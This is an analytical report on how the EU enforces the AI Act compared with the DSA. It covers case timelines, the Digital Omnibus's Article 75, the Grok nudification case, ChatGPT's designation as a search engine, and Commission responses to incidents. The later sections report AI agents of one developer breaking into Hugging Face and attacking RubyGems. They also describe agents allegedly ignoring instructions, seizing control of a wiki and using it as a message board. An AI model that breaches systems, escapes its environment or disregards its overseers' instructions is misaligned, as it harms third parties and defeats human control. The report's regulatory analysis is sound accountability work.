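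The AI Act regulation's articles on deadlines come from the DMA regulation. They match its Articles 9 and 10 almost word for word, including the rule that a period starts on the next working day, and the DSA regulation has nothing like them. The AI Act regulation must draw on both texts, or on a later Commission template that combined them.

Competition procedure supplied the basic sequence for all three digital regulations: a written accusation, access to the file and a reply. The regulations made one important change, to file access. In a competition case, the accused company can normally read most of the file, with business secrets removed. Under the digital regulations, only its outside lawyers and experts are entitled to see that much. The Commission introduced this arrangement for the DMA, which DG CONNECT and the competition department enforce together, and used it again for the DSA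 two months later.

The AI Office therefore inherited a lot of DSA text but hardly any experience from DSA cases. The Commission adopted the DSA regulation two months before the first platforms had to comply with their special duties and six months before it opened the case against X, so the copied clauses can't reflect what officials learned from that case. The longer minimum time for a reply and the earlier emergency orders could reflect such lessons, but the recitals to the AI Act regulation don't mention DSA practice.

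### How long a model case might take

The three DSA cases that led to fines took 19 months (Temu), almost 24 (X) and 28 (AliExpress) from opening to decision. Preliminary findings came after 7 to 15 months. If the Commission opened a case against a model provider in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, it would issue preliminary findings between August 2027 and April 2028, and a fine between August 2028 and May 2029. A court challenge would probably add at least a year and a half.

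Three cases are a small sample, and the cases with the simplest breaches were not the fastest. Anyone could see how X sold its checkmarks, yet that case took longer than Temu's, which required test purchases and a detailed critique of a risk assessment. Trade tensions with the United States may explain part of the difference, and they could also slow a case against an American AI company.

The Commission has worked faster under the DMA. It fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, 13 months after opening those cases. Unlike the DSA and the AI Act, the DMA sets a target of 12 months. The AI Office can also collect much of its evidence before it opens proceedings, as it has been doing with OpenAI and Anthropic, but this would shorten the official length of a case more than the total time it takes.

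The first model case will raise legal questions that no court has answered, including whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. Technical evaluations would add time, and the AI Office has fewer people than the DSA team. A case about a missing training summary could be quick, but one about whether a company had properly assessed the risk of losing control of its model will probably take at least as long as the platform cases.

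By the time the Commission issues a fine, the provider may have replaced the model several times. The Commission could still punish the old breach, because the limitation period is five years. But to protect people while a dangerous model is in use, it would need an Article 93 request, an emergency order or a quick settlement. The TikTok Lite case is the best precedent for speed. TikTok withdrew the rewards within two days, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding after three and a half months.

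## Chatbots and AI features that fall under both laws

A chatbot inside a social network is a feature of the platform and also an AI system built on a model, so the platform directorates and the AI Office can both investigate it. Lawmakers expected this overlap when they finished the AI Act in 2024, and they relied mostly on the DSA to handle it. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI gave the AI Office a much larger role. By then the platform directorates had opened a case about Grok, and the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA about a month later.

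### The presumption in recital 118

The DSA's risk-management rules already apply to AI models and systems that a company builds into a very large platform or search engine. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the Commission should therefore presume that the company also meets the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge in the model.

If Google adds a new model to Google Search, the DSA requires it to assess whether the model's answers could mislead voters. Recital 118 of the AI Act would spare Google a second assessment of that risk. The recital would not cover the risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, which an assessment of a search engine is unlikely to examine in depth. It also would not replace duties that have no counterpart in the DSA, such as having a copyright policy.

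The presumption has limited legal force because it appears only in a recital. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble of an EU law has no binding force and can't justify a departure from the law's articles. Articles 53 and 55 contain no exception for models inside platforms. If the AI Office asked Google for a complete Model Report, Google could cite the recital to support a narrow reading of its duties, but probably not to justify refusing.

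It is also unclear how the presumption works when one company runs the platform and another makes the model. Microsoft assesses the risks of Bing, which has used OpenAI's models. That assessment can't cover what the models do in thousands of other products, so it would be strange to excuse OpenAI from assessing them on that basis. The most sensible reading is that the presumption applies only to the model's use inside the platform.

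### What the Omnibus changed in Article 75

The original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, made this competence exclusive, so national authorities can no longer act against the providers of such systems themselves. The new Article 75(1) covers:

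- (a) systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider or companies in the same group developed both;
- (b) systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine.

The Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to centralise oversight of AI in very large services, but its draft covered other AI systems only if the "same provider" had made both the system and the model. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the extension to corporate groups matches the Council's negotiating position of March 2026. Without the extension, a group could have avoided the AI Office's oversight by putting its model and its chatbot in different subsidiaries.

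National authorities and the AI Office now divide supervision of Microsoft's Copilot. National authorities supervise versions for office software that rely on OpenAI's models, because Microsoft and OpenAI are separate corporate groups. The AI Office supervises the Copilot features in Bing, whoever made the model, because Bing is a designated search engine.

Point (a) has four exceptions. National authorities keep a system if it:

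- relates to a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device;
- is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- comes from a police force, a border authority or a financial institution that the Act assigns to a specialised supervisor;
- helps courts to administer justice.

None of these exceptions applies to point (b). As worded, national authorities would still supervise a diagnostic tool that qualifies as a medical device if OpenAI sold it separately, but the AI Office would supervise it if Google built it into its search engine. Lawmakers may not have intended that result.

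Point (b) also covers AI that users hardly notice, such as the system that ranks videos on TikTok. Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements don't apply to ranking systems, but the Act's ban on harmful manipulation does. The platform directorates are investigating TikTok's addictive design under the DSA, and the AI Office could in principle examine the same ranking system under that ban.

The AI Office has authority over people and businesses using an AI system only if they belong to the provider's group. If a man uses Grok to make a nude picture of a colleague, a national authority has to deal with him. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a provider. They must give reasons, and the Office has four months to tell them whether it will act. If it declines, they can't take over the case.

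### Powers much like those of the DSA

For these AI systems, the AI Office has the inspection, access and retention powers that it lacks for models. Articles 75a to 75c give it several other powers:

- It can ask for information by simple request or by decision, as under the DSA.
- It can accept binding commitments on any suspected breach, and fine a company that breaks them.
- It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, for example on a company that ignores a decision.
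- It can restrict, withdraw or recall a system, after notifying the national authority concerned.
- It can reclaim the full cost of its work, including staff, from a company that breaks the rules.

Lawmakers thus settled several points for AI systems that remain unclear for models, such as whether the Commission can fine a company for breaking its commitments. They also borrowed the wording of the rule that the AI Office's preliminary findings must explain the measures it is considering. It matches Article 73 of the DSA almost word for word, but may have come from the Digital Markets Act, which has nearly the same sentence. The AI Office's powers over chatbots are now much closer to those of the platform directorates than its powers over the models inside them are.

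The right to reclaim costs can't replace the DSA's supervisory fee. The AI Office can use that right only where a company has broken the rules, so reclaimed costs can't pay for staff in advance or for an investigation that finds no breach.

### Which team goes first

The Omnibus sets an order of work, but only in recital 32. For AI in a very large platform or search engine, the "first point of entry" is the company's risk assessment, safeguards and audit under the DSA, which the platform directorates examine. The directorates may ask the AI Office for its opinion on any risk assessment carried out under the AI Act, and on whether one of the Act's bans applies. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

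The platform directorates don't have to ask the AI Office, which has no deadline for answering if they do. The AI Office can also open its own case before the DSA case ends. This flexibility is useful because an image generator that harms people every day calls for a faster response than a dispute about labels. But the Omnibus has no rule for which team must act if both hesitate.

The two teams also need the company's consent before using each other's information. As worded, paragraph 8 is stricter for material collected under Article 75a, because it doesn't mention consent.

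If X gave the platform directorates an internal report on Grok, they could presumably show it to the AI Office when asking for its opinion, because the opinion serves the DSA case. But the AI Office could not use the report as evidence in its own case. It would have to request the report from X separately, even though the platform directorates are in the same department.

In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, however, the Court of Justice held that national competition authorities didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia" about documents from the Commission. They couldn't use the documents as evidence, but they could rely on them as a reason to open a case. If the same principle applies here, a company that refuses consent can delay an AI Office case but not prevent one. Some companies may prefer to consent, to avoid answering the same questions twice.

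### Grok on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could get Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short written instruction, and some used it to undress women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. In January 2026, after an international outcry, X announced that it had blocked such edits. Elon Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

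On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal case to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA set out the relevant duties (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). One question is whether X assessed Grok specifically, and sent the Commission the result, before the launch. The Irish coordinator is helping with the investigation (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*).

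X's published assessments look like a serious weakness in its defence. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly reports mentioned Grok as a risk. X also classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk, and its discussion of minors dealt mostly with age checks and access to the platform.

X might argue that Grok is a separate service, provided by another company in the group, xAI, and that the DSA's duties apply only to the social network. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", both of which Article 34 covers. Her conclusion is convincing for the version of Grok that answers people publicly on X, because the platform both helps make the pictures and spreads them. It is harder to apply to Grok's own website and app, because the Commission has not designated them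 and a picture made there reaches X only if someone posts it.

A platform's yearly assessment would be worth very little if the platform could choose which features to leave out. Vergnolle therefore wants the Commission to use the case to define what counts as a related system, which would also matter for ChatGPT.

The AI Office could do little at the time, because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect and the AI Act did not yet ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. xAI had signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, so the Office could raise the issue informally, but it couldn't demand an answer. Even if the Office had had full powers, the Act's duties on models would have been poorly suited to the case, since fake nudes probably fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk.

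The affair also exposes a flaw in recital 118. xAI could claim that the DSA covers the risks of its model on X and that the AI Office should therefore presume the matching AI Act duties fulfilled. But that presumption would rest on assessments that never mentioned Grok. The Commission's best reply is that a company can't benefit from a DSA assessment it hasn't carried out, though the recital doesn't expressly make that a condition.

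The case was still open in early December 2026, apparently without preliminary findings. Ten months is not unusually long compared with earlier DSA cases, but it is long for a case in which, as Vergnolle points out, there is little doubt that the content is illegal.

### The ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

The Commission's Omnibus proposal contained no such ban. The Council and Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, two months after the Commission opened the Grok case. Parliament adopted the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

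It covers AI systems that produce realistic pictures, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can obtain it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

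A person or business that uses a system breaks the rule only if their purpose is to make such material. Cartoons fall outside the ban on non-consensual images, as do edits that don't make an existing picture more explicit.

Grok would fall under the second situation, since xAI offers it as a general assistant. The AI Office would have to test whether users can still get such pictures and whether xAI's safeguards are good enough. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Testing for child abuse images could itself be a crime, so recital 13 refers to a legal defence for legitimate safety testing.

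The ban doesn't cover the pictures Grok made last winter, because it didn't apply then. The Commission can punish X for those only through the DSA case. If Grok produced similar pictures today, the platform directorates could pursue X for failing to reduce a systemic risk, and the AI Office could pursue xAI for offering a banned system. The AI Office could fine xAI up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of 6% under the DSA.

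National authorities have to deal with most small "nudification" apps, which exist mainly to undress people in photographs, because many of their makers probably rely on someone else's model and an app that people download from an app store is presumably not "built into" the store. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites the day after it began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

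The platform directorates can use the DSA to police the services through which people find nudification apps, while the AI Act targets the apps' makers. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent DSA information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. This is the clearest example so far of the two laws working together.

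Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another ban when it had not yet vigorously enforced its existing rules. That is a fair objection for Grok on X, because the DSA applied there from the start. But the DSA requires platforms to manage risks and doesn't forbid anyone to sell the tool, and its duties for very large services don't apply to a small app or Grok's own website. Virkkunen defended the ban by saying that removing pictures after the harm is done is not nearly enough.

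### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT started as a chatbot without web access. OpenAI later added a search function, and since 2024 it has treated ChatGPT as an online search engine in its DSA transparency reports, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). In the six months to March 2025, the search function had about 41 million average monthly users in the EU, slightly below the threshold of 45 million. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. The figure for the six months to March 2026 was 159.1 million.

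The Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. It designated ChatGPT on 31 August (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), ten months after OpenAI reported numbers far above the threshold.

The difficulty was whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the DSA, not whether it had enough users. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and that returns results in any format. ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users and designate it. The words "any format" support this reading, as does recital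 119 of the AI Act, which gives almost exactly this example, a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. Lawmakers had therefore foreseen the question two years before the Commission answered it.

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content, and OpenAI could have used that in court. The search engine label avoids this implication, but it doesn't settle who is liable when ChatGPT gives a false answer.

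#### Does the designation cover conversations?

MLex reported that, before the designation, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. Stan, citing Politico, says the designation is too narrow to cover most conversations. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the person then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for.

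Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the chat and search functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a related system under Article 34, a term that also matters for Grok. Even if it doesn't count as one, OpenAI would have to examine how its model's design and training data affect search answers.

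Vermeulen and Lemoine's argument has a good practical basis. Search and conversation share one model and one text box, and ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search, so an assessment that excluded answers given without a search would be artificial. The best counterargument comes from their own example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. OpenAI could argue that a private conversation with a chatbot is more like a message than a search.

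Suppose a teenager talks to ChatGPT about self-harm for weeks, and ChatGPT never searches the web. If the chat function is a related system, OpenAI has to assess the risk to minors and to mental well-being under the DSA. If it isn't, only the AI Office, of the two teams, could act. It could check whether ChatGPT makes clear that it is an AI, and whether it manipulates people or exploits their age in ways that the AI Act bans. A chatbot that responds badly to a vulnerable person might break neither rule. The duties on models would apply only if the risk were specific to the most advanced models.

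#### What the designation adds

From January, the platform directorates can enforce the duties on risk assessment, safeguards and audits in Articles 34, 35 and 37. OpenAI plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, and Article 39 will require it to keep a public archive of them. Article 40 will let approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable access to a provider's data.

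The AI Office was already responsible for ChatGPT under Article 75(1)(a), because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models. Since the designation, it is also responsible under point (b), to which the four exceptions don't apply. Recital 118 now covers OpenAI's models inside ChatGPT, so the company could try to use its DSA assessment to narrow its obligations to the AI Office. That would be easiest for harmful manipulation, which both laws cover, and hardest for cyberattacks or loss of control. This would not work for the same models when OpenAI sells them to other businesses.

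ChatGPT may also come under a third law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that designating ChatGPT under that Act no longer looks far-fetched, if OpenAI meets the Act's tests.

### When both teams act on one product

| Product | Platform directorates, DSA | AI Office, AI Act | Gap or double handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok inside X | Articles 34 and 35; case open since January 2026 | Article 5 ban, through Article 75(1)(a) and (b) | Two cases possible over new pictures |
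| Grok's own website and app | Not designated | Article 5 ban, through Article 75(1)(a) | No DSA assessment unless it is a related system |
| ChatGPT's search function | Articles 34, 35 and 37 from January 2027 | Articles 5 and 50, through Article 75(1)(a) and (b) | Both examine the same answers |
| ChatGPT without search | Only if it is a related system | Articles 5 and 50, through Article 75(1)(a) and (b) | Risks to users' well-being may go unassessed |
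| Small nudification app on another company's model | Only the app stores and search engines that lead to it | None; national authorities enforce the ban | Depends on each country's readiness |

Technology companies often complain that the EU's digital laws overlap. A company in the first row could face a separate investigation and fine under each law, and the two fines together could in theory reach 13% of worldwide turnover.

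EU law limits such double punishment but doesn't rule it out. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted two proceedings over the same facts, provided that the laws pursue different aims and the authorities coordinate, act close together in time and keep the total penalty proportionate. The case concerned a Belgian postal company that had faced both the postal regulator and the competition authority. Recital 32 of the Omnibus follows the same approach. Under it, enforcers should take account of fines already imposed in a final decision on the same provider for the same conduct.

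The Commission could defend two cases about Grok on this basis, because the DSA concerns how X manages its platform and the ban concerns what xAI puts on the market. It would still have to run both cases at about the same time, which is difficult when one team is almost a year ahead of the other. If X and xAI insist that they are separate companies to keep Grok out of X's risk assessment, they will find it harder to argue that the Commission is punishing the same provider twice.

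## The first months of AI Act enforcement compared with those of the DSA

In January 2026 the platform directorates could open a case about Grok, while the AI Office could only raise the matter informally with xAI, because lawmakers had timed the two laws differently. The DSA gave the Commission its powers nine months before any platform had special duties, whereas the AI Act gave model providers duties a year before the Commission could enforce them.

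### Two opening sequences

The DSA started as follows:

- **16 November 2022.** The DSA enters into force, and the Commission's powers over very large services apply from the same day.
- **25 April 2023.** The Commission designates the first 19 services.
- **June and July 2023.** Officials hold voluntary "stress tests" with Twitter (soon renamed X) and TikTok to see how ready they are.
- **25 August 2023.** The special duties begin to apply to the first 19 services.
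- **12 October 2023.** The Commission sends its first formal request for information, to X, five days after the Hamas attack on Israel.
- **October to December 2023.** Requests go to Meta, TikTok, AliExpress, YouTube, Snapchat and others.
- **18 December 2023.** The Commission opens its first formal proceedings, against X.

The AI Act's rules on models started differently:

- **2 August 2025.** The duties begin to apply to providers of new general-purpose models.
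- **August 2025 to July 2026.** The AI Office holds technical compliance dialogues with providers.
- **July 2026.** OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's powers to enforce the duties begin to apply.
- **24 August 2026.** The AI Office sends its first formal requests, to more than 30 companies.
- **11 September 2026.** A Commission spokesperson warns that the Commission can restrict or recall models.
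- **9 October 2026.** News agencies report formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agent incidents.
- **Early December 2026.** The Commission is assessing the replies and has opened no formal proceedings.

The fairest starting point for comparing speed is the first day on which companies had duties and the Commission could enforce them.

| | DSA, very large services | AI Act, general-purpose models |
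|---|---|---|
| First day with both duties and powers | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request | After 48 days | After 22 days |
| First formal proceedings | After 115 days | None after 125 days, on 5 December 2026 |

The AI Office sent its first letters sooner than the DSA enforcers did and is ten days behind them in opening a case, too small a gap to mean much. May 2027, the nine-month mark, will allow a better comparison. Nine months after the first DSA duties took effect, the Commission had opened six cases, one each against X and AliExpress and two each against TikTok and Meta. Lawfare credits the early DSA cases with making platforms take compliance more seriously, although none led to a fine in the first year.

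The first letters also had different causes. The Commission wrote to X in response to an emergency, when it had only just received the platforms' first risk assessments. The AI Office had been reading documents from model providers for a year, so it could send a planned round of questions to companies whose documents had gaps.

### A year of duties without powers

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the year without enforcement as meant for adjustment. Article 111 of the AI Act gives providers longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. In July 2025 the Commission told companies signing the Code of Practice that it would assume good faith if they did not carry out every commitment immediately.

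Under the DSA, platforms had four months to prepare after their designation. The Commission could demand documents and open a case from the first day their duties applied, without the one-year wait that the AI Act set for general-purpose AI models.

The AI Act's timing may limit what the Commission can do about the agent incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, after two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents in May. Article 101, which allows fines on model providers, did not apply until August. A company could argue that the Commission can't punish a breach that was over by then, because EU law bars retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August, such as an uncorrected risk assessment or an unreported incident.

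### What the technical compliance dialogues are

The AI Office discusses systemic risks with providers informally in technical compliance dialogues, which the AI Act doesn't mention. The Act does provide for a more formal "structured dialogue", which can lead to binding commitments.

When explaining the enforcement powers, the European Commission called the technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and helping providers with questions. It said they would continue after August 2026 and might become more intensive.

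A provider might conclude in its Model Report that a model can't seriously help with cyberattacks, even though its tests gave the model only a few minutes per task. In a dialogue, an AI Office specialist could point out that real attackers would let the model run for days. The provider could then repeat the tests with more time and send a revised report. If the first report arrived before the model's release, this might happen before anyone could misuse the model, whereas a formal case would take many months.

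The provider can also refuse an informal request. Before August 2026 the Office could not compel an answer, which is why Virkkunen told Parliament that information requests and access to models "will become mandatory" that month, according to Agence Europe. Even now, the fines for incomplete or misleading answers apply only to formal requests under Article 91. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore risked no fine for such an answer about the incidents until the Office sent them formal requests.

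Another weakness is that the Commission doesn't publish what it asked in a dialogue or what the provider changed. Outsiders can't tell if a provider ignores the advice, and the Office gets no public credit if a dialogue makes a model safer.

### Whether the DSA had anything similar

The closest DSA parallel to the AI Office's dialogues is the stress tests of summer 2023. In June a Commission team went to Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco to rehearse how the company would meet its new duties. Breton, who was there, said Twitter was taking the exercise seriously. TikTok had a similar test in July. Like the dialogues, the tests were voluntary and gave officials an early view of a company's weak points. But they were short, and the Commission opened a case against X within six months of its test and against TikTok within about seven.

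Platforms also had an older cooperative arrangement, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which dates from 2018. Its 2022 version created a permanent task force in which the Commission meets the signatories. The AI Office runs a similar group for companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the group's fourth meeting, held on 17 July 2026.

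At that meeting the AI Office said that providers' monitoring after release can include studying how people use a model. The group also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing a riskier model because a competitor has already released an unsafe one. The Office told the companies that they could use such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and safeguards. It gave this useful guidance on one of the most dangerous loopholes in a voluntary safety policy two weeks before it could fine anyone.

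The DSA and the AI Act both have a voluntary code and a regular meeting of signatories. They differ mostly in how the Commission treats individual companies. The DSA enforcers also talk to platforms informally, but they have had binding powers from the start. The AI Office had only informal contact with companies in its first year, and then decided to keep this as its normal first step.

### How the Commission responded to the agent incidents

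The Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reported. But OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, so his complaint may better describe how members of Parliament found out.

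Two more cases followed in September, both about events in May. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki, DseWiki, as a message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) described thousands of agents that allegedly ignored instructions and took control of the site. On 7 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI and was in close contact with the company. According to Cornelißen, he would not say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

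The arrival date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks and reported only in September, and the incident was serious enough to qualify, the company may have missed the deadline.

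On 11 September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. This time OpenAI filed no formal report at all, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI could argue that the attack fell below that threshold, and the Commission has not publicly accused it of breaking the rule.

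#### The warning of 11 September

At the Commission's press briefing on the day of the RubyGems revelations, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier answered, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order," in remarks Cornelißen quotes from AFP. He said the AI Act was now "fully enforced" and mentioned the Commission's power to recall a model in extreme cases.

Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. The threat may not suit these incidents very well, because a recall removes a model from the EU market, and there would be nothing to recall if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The part of the warning about reporting may have been more useful. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what a company would do next.

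The EU had by then obtained some technical access without using its powers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The tests give the EU some knowledge of what the models can do, but they are not an evaluation under Article 92 and don't by themselves advance a case.

#### Formal steps since September

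On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests under the Act had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the requests covered three topics, one of which was security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

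In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. It is unclear whether this was a second round of requests or journalists were reporting the October questions in more detail. Some journalists were already using the word "investigation" in the autumn, but in early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", as Stanciuc reports.

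Bloomberg's sources also described how the Commission might get around the exemption for research. It could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, rather than accuse the companies of running a test that went wrong. A company could still reply that the duty to assess risks starts only with a model it intends to sell.

The Commission must consult the AI Board before it tests a model. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk. The AI Office could presumably consult members between meetings if a matter were urgent.

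### Criticism from Parliament, and the Commission's answer

Axel Voss made the sharpest criticism, in a Politico podcast that Uuk summarises. Voss belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and is regarded as an ally of hers. He accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and said its working methods were unsuited to such rapid change. In his view, enforcement was too weak and the Commission had neglected liability for damage caused by AI. He had been calling for many more enforcement staff since 2024.

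Two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the open letter to EU leaders that Pour Demain, The Future Society and the AI safety organisation CeSIA wrote in November. The letter asks the Commission to follow up its information requests, if necessary, with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

The Commission has mostly replied by defending the law. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the existing rules were perfectly adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the AI Office had started enforcing them, citing the requests it had sent. On resources, the Commission can point to its plans to recruit more staff in 2027.

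This doesn't really answer Voss, who complained about how the Commission uses the rules rather than about the rules themselves. The charge of slowness is only partly fair, because the AI Office has moved about as fast since its powers began as the platform enforcers did. It is still slow relative to the technology, since seven months after the May incidents nobody outside the Commission knows whether the Commission considers them a breach. Van Lanschot and Sieper's demand will be easier to judge once the Commission has decided what to do with the two companies' replies.

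### What officials have acknowledged learning from the DSA

The financial statement for the Omnibus contains the clearest written acknowledgement of lessons from DSA enforcement. It lists two, one on investigation procedures and one on cooperation with national authorities. This evidence is direct but modest, because the Commission's template for such statements has a standard heading on lessons from similar experiences, and officials had to write something there. The statement also concerned the Office's new duties over AI systems, and neither lesson explains why the Office prefers dialogue with model providers.

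The European Commission did not refer to platforms when it publicly explained that preference. The text that the procedural regulation copies from the DSA is no evidence of lessons from DSA cases either.

In a Lawfare article published three months before the AI Office's powers began, Joel Christoph, an outside researcher, called the DSA the closest precedent for the Office and urged it to act as promptly as the platform enforcers had. The Office did act promptly, but it did not follow his suggestion to question all signatories of the Code, so his article is poor evidence of what officials were thinking.

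People can also share knowledge without writing it down. Viola has been director-general throughout. Stengg, the adviser in Virkkunen's cabinet who covers both laws, once ran DG CONNECT's unit for e-commerce and platforms, and later worked on digital policy for Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who presented the DSA proposal with Breton. Anyone in the AI Office could easily have asked how the X case had gone. But Lena-Maria Böswald of interface studied ChatGPT's position under the two laws in 2026 and, according to Uuk, concluded that the main remaining gap was institutional. That suggests the exchange between the teams was still limited.

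Better evidence could come from an internal handbook for AI Act cases, a record of DSA case handlers training AI Office staff, or an official's account of how the X or Temu case influenced a decision. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic might also provide evidence. Since late 2024, DSA enforcers have regularly ordered companies to keep documents when a serious problem emerges. If the AI Office asked the two companies early on to preserve the agents' logs, even though the AI Act gives it no express power to require this, that would suggest it learned the practice from DSA cases.

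### Other explanations for the AI Office's style

#### Cooperation over the Code

The AI Office spent most of a year organising the drafting of the Code, in which model providers took part. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists codes and guidelines among the AI Office's responsibilities, alongside its sole authority to enforce the model rules. The same small office therefore helped companies agree on the Code and now checks whether they follow it. It would be natural for its staff to start by phoning people they already know. The August requests went mainly to companies without such a relationship.

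The experience with platforms shows that a voluntary code doesn't have to delay enforcement. TikTok and Meta had signed the disinformation code, and the Commission still opened cases against both within nine months. X had left the code in May 2023 and was the first company to face proceedings, although the Commission had many other reasons to act, given X's conduct.

Comparing a signatory of the Code for general-purpose models with a non-signatory that has the same problem would test this explanation. Meta has not signed the Code. If Meta receives a formal request over a weak risk assessment and a signatory with an equally weak one receives only a call, the signatory's relationship with the regulator probably matters. However, the Commission openly promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, so the difference could also reflect deliberate policy.

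#### Limited staff

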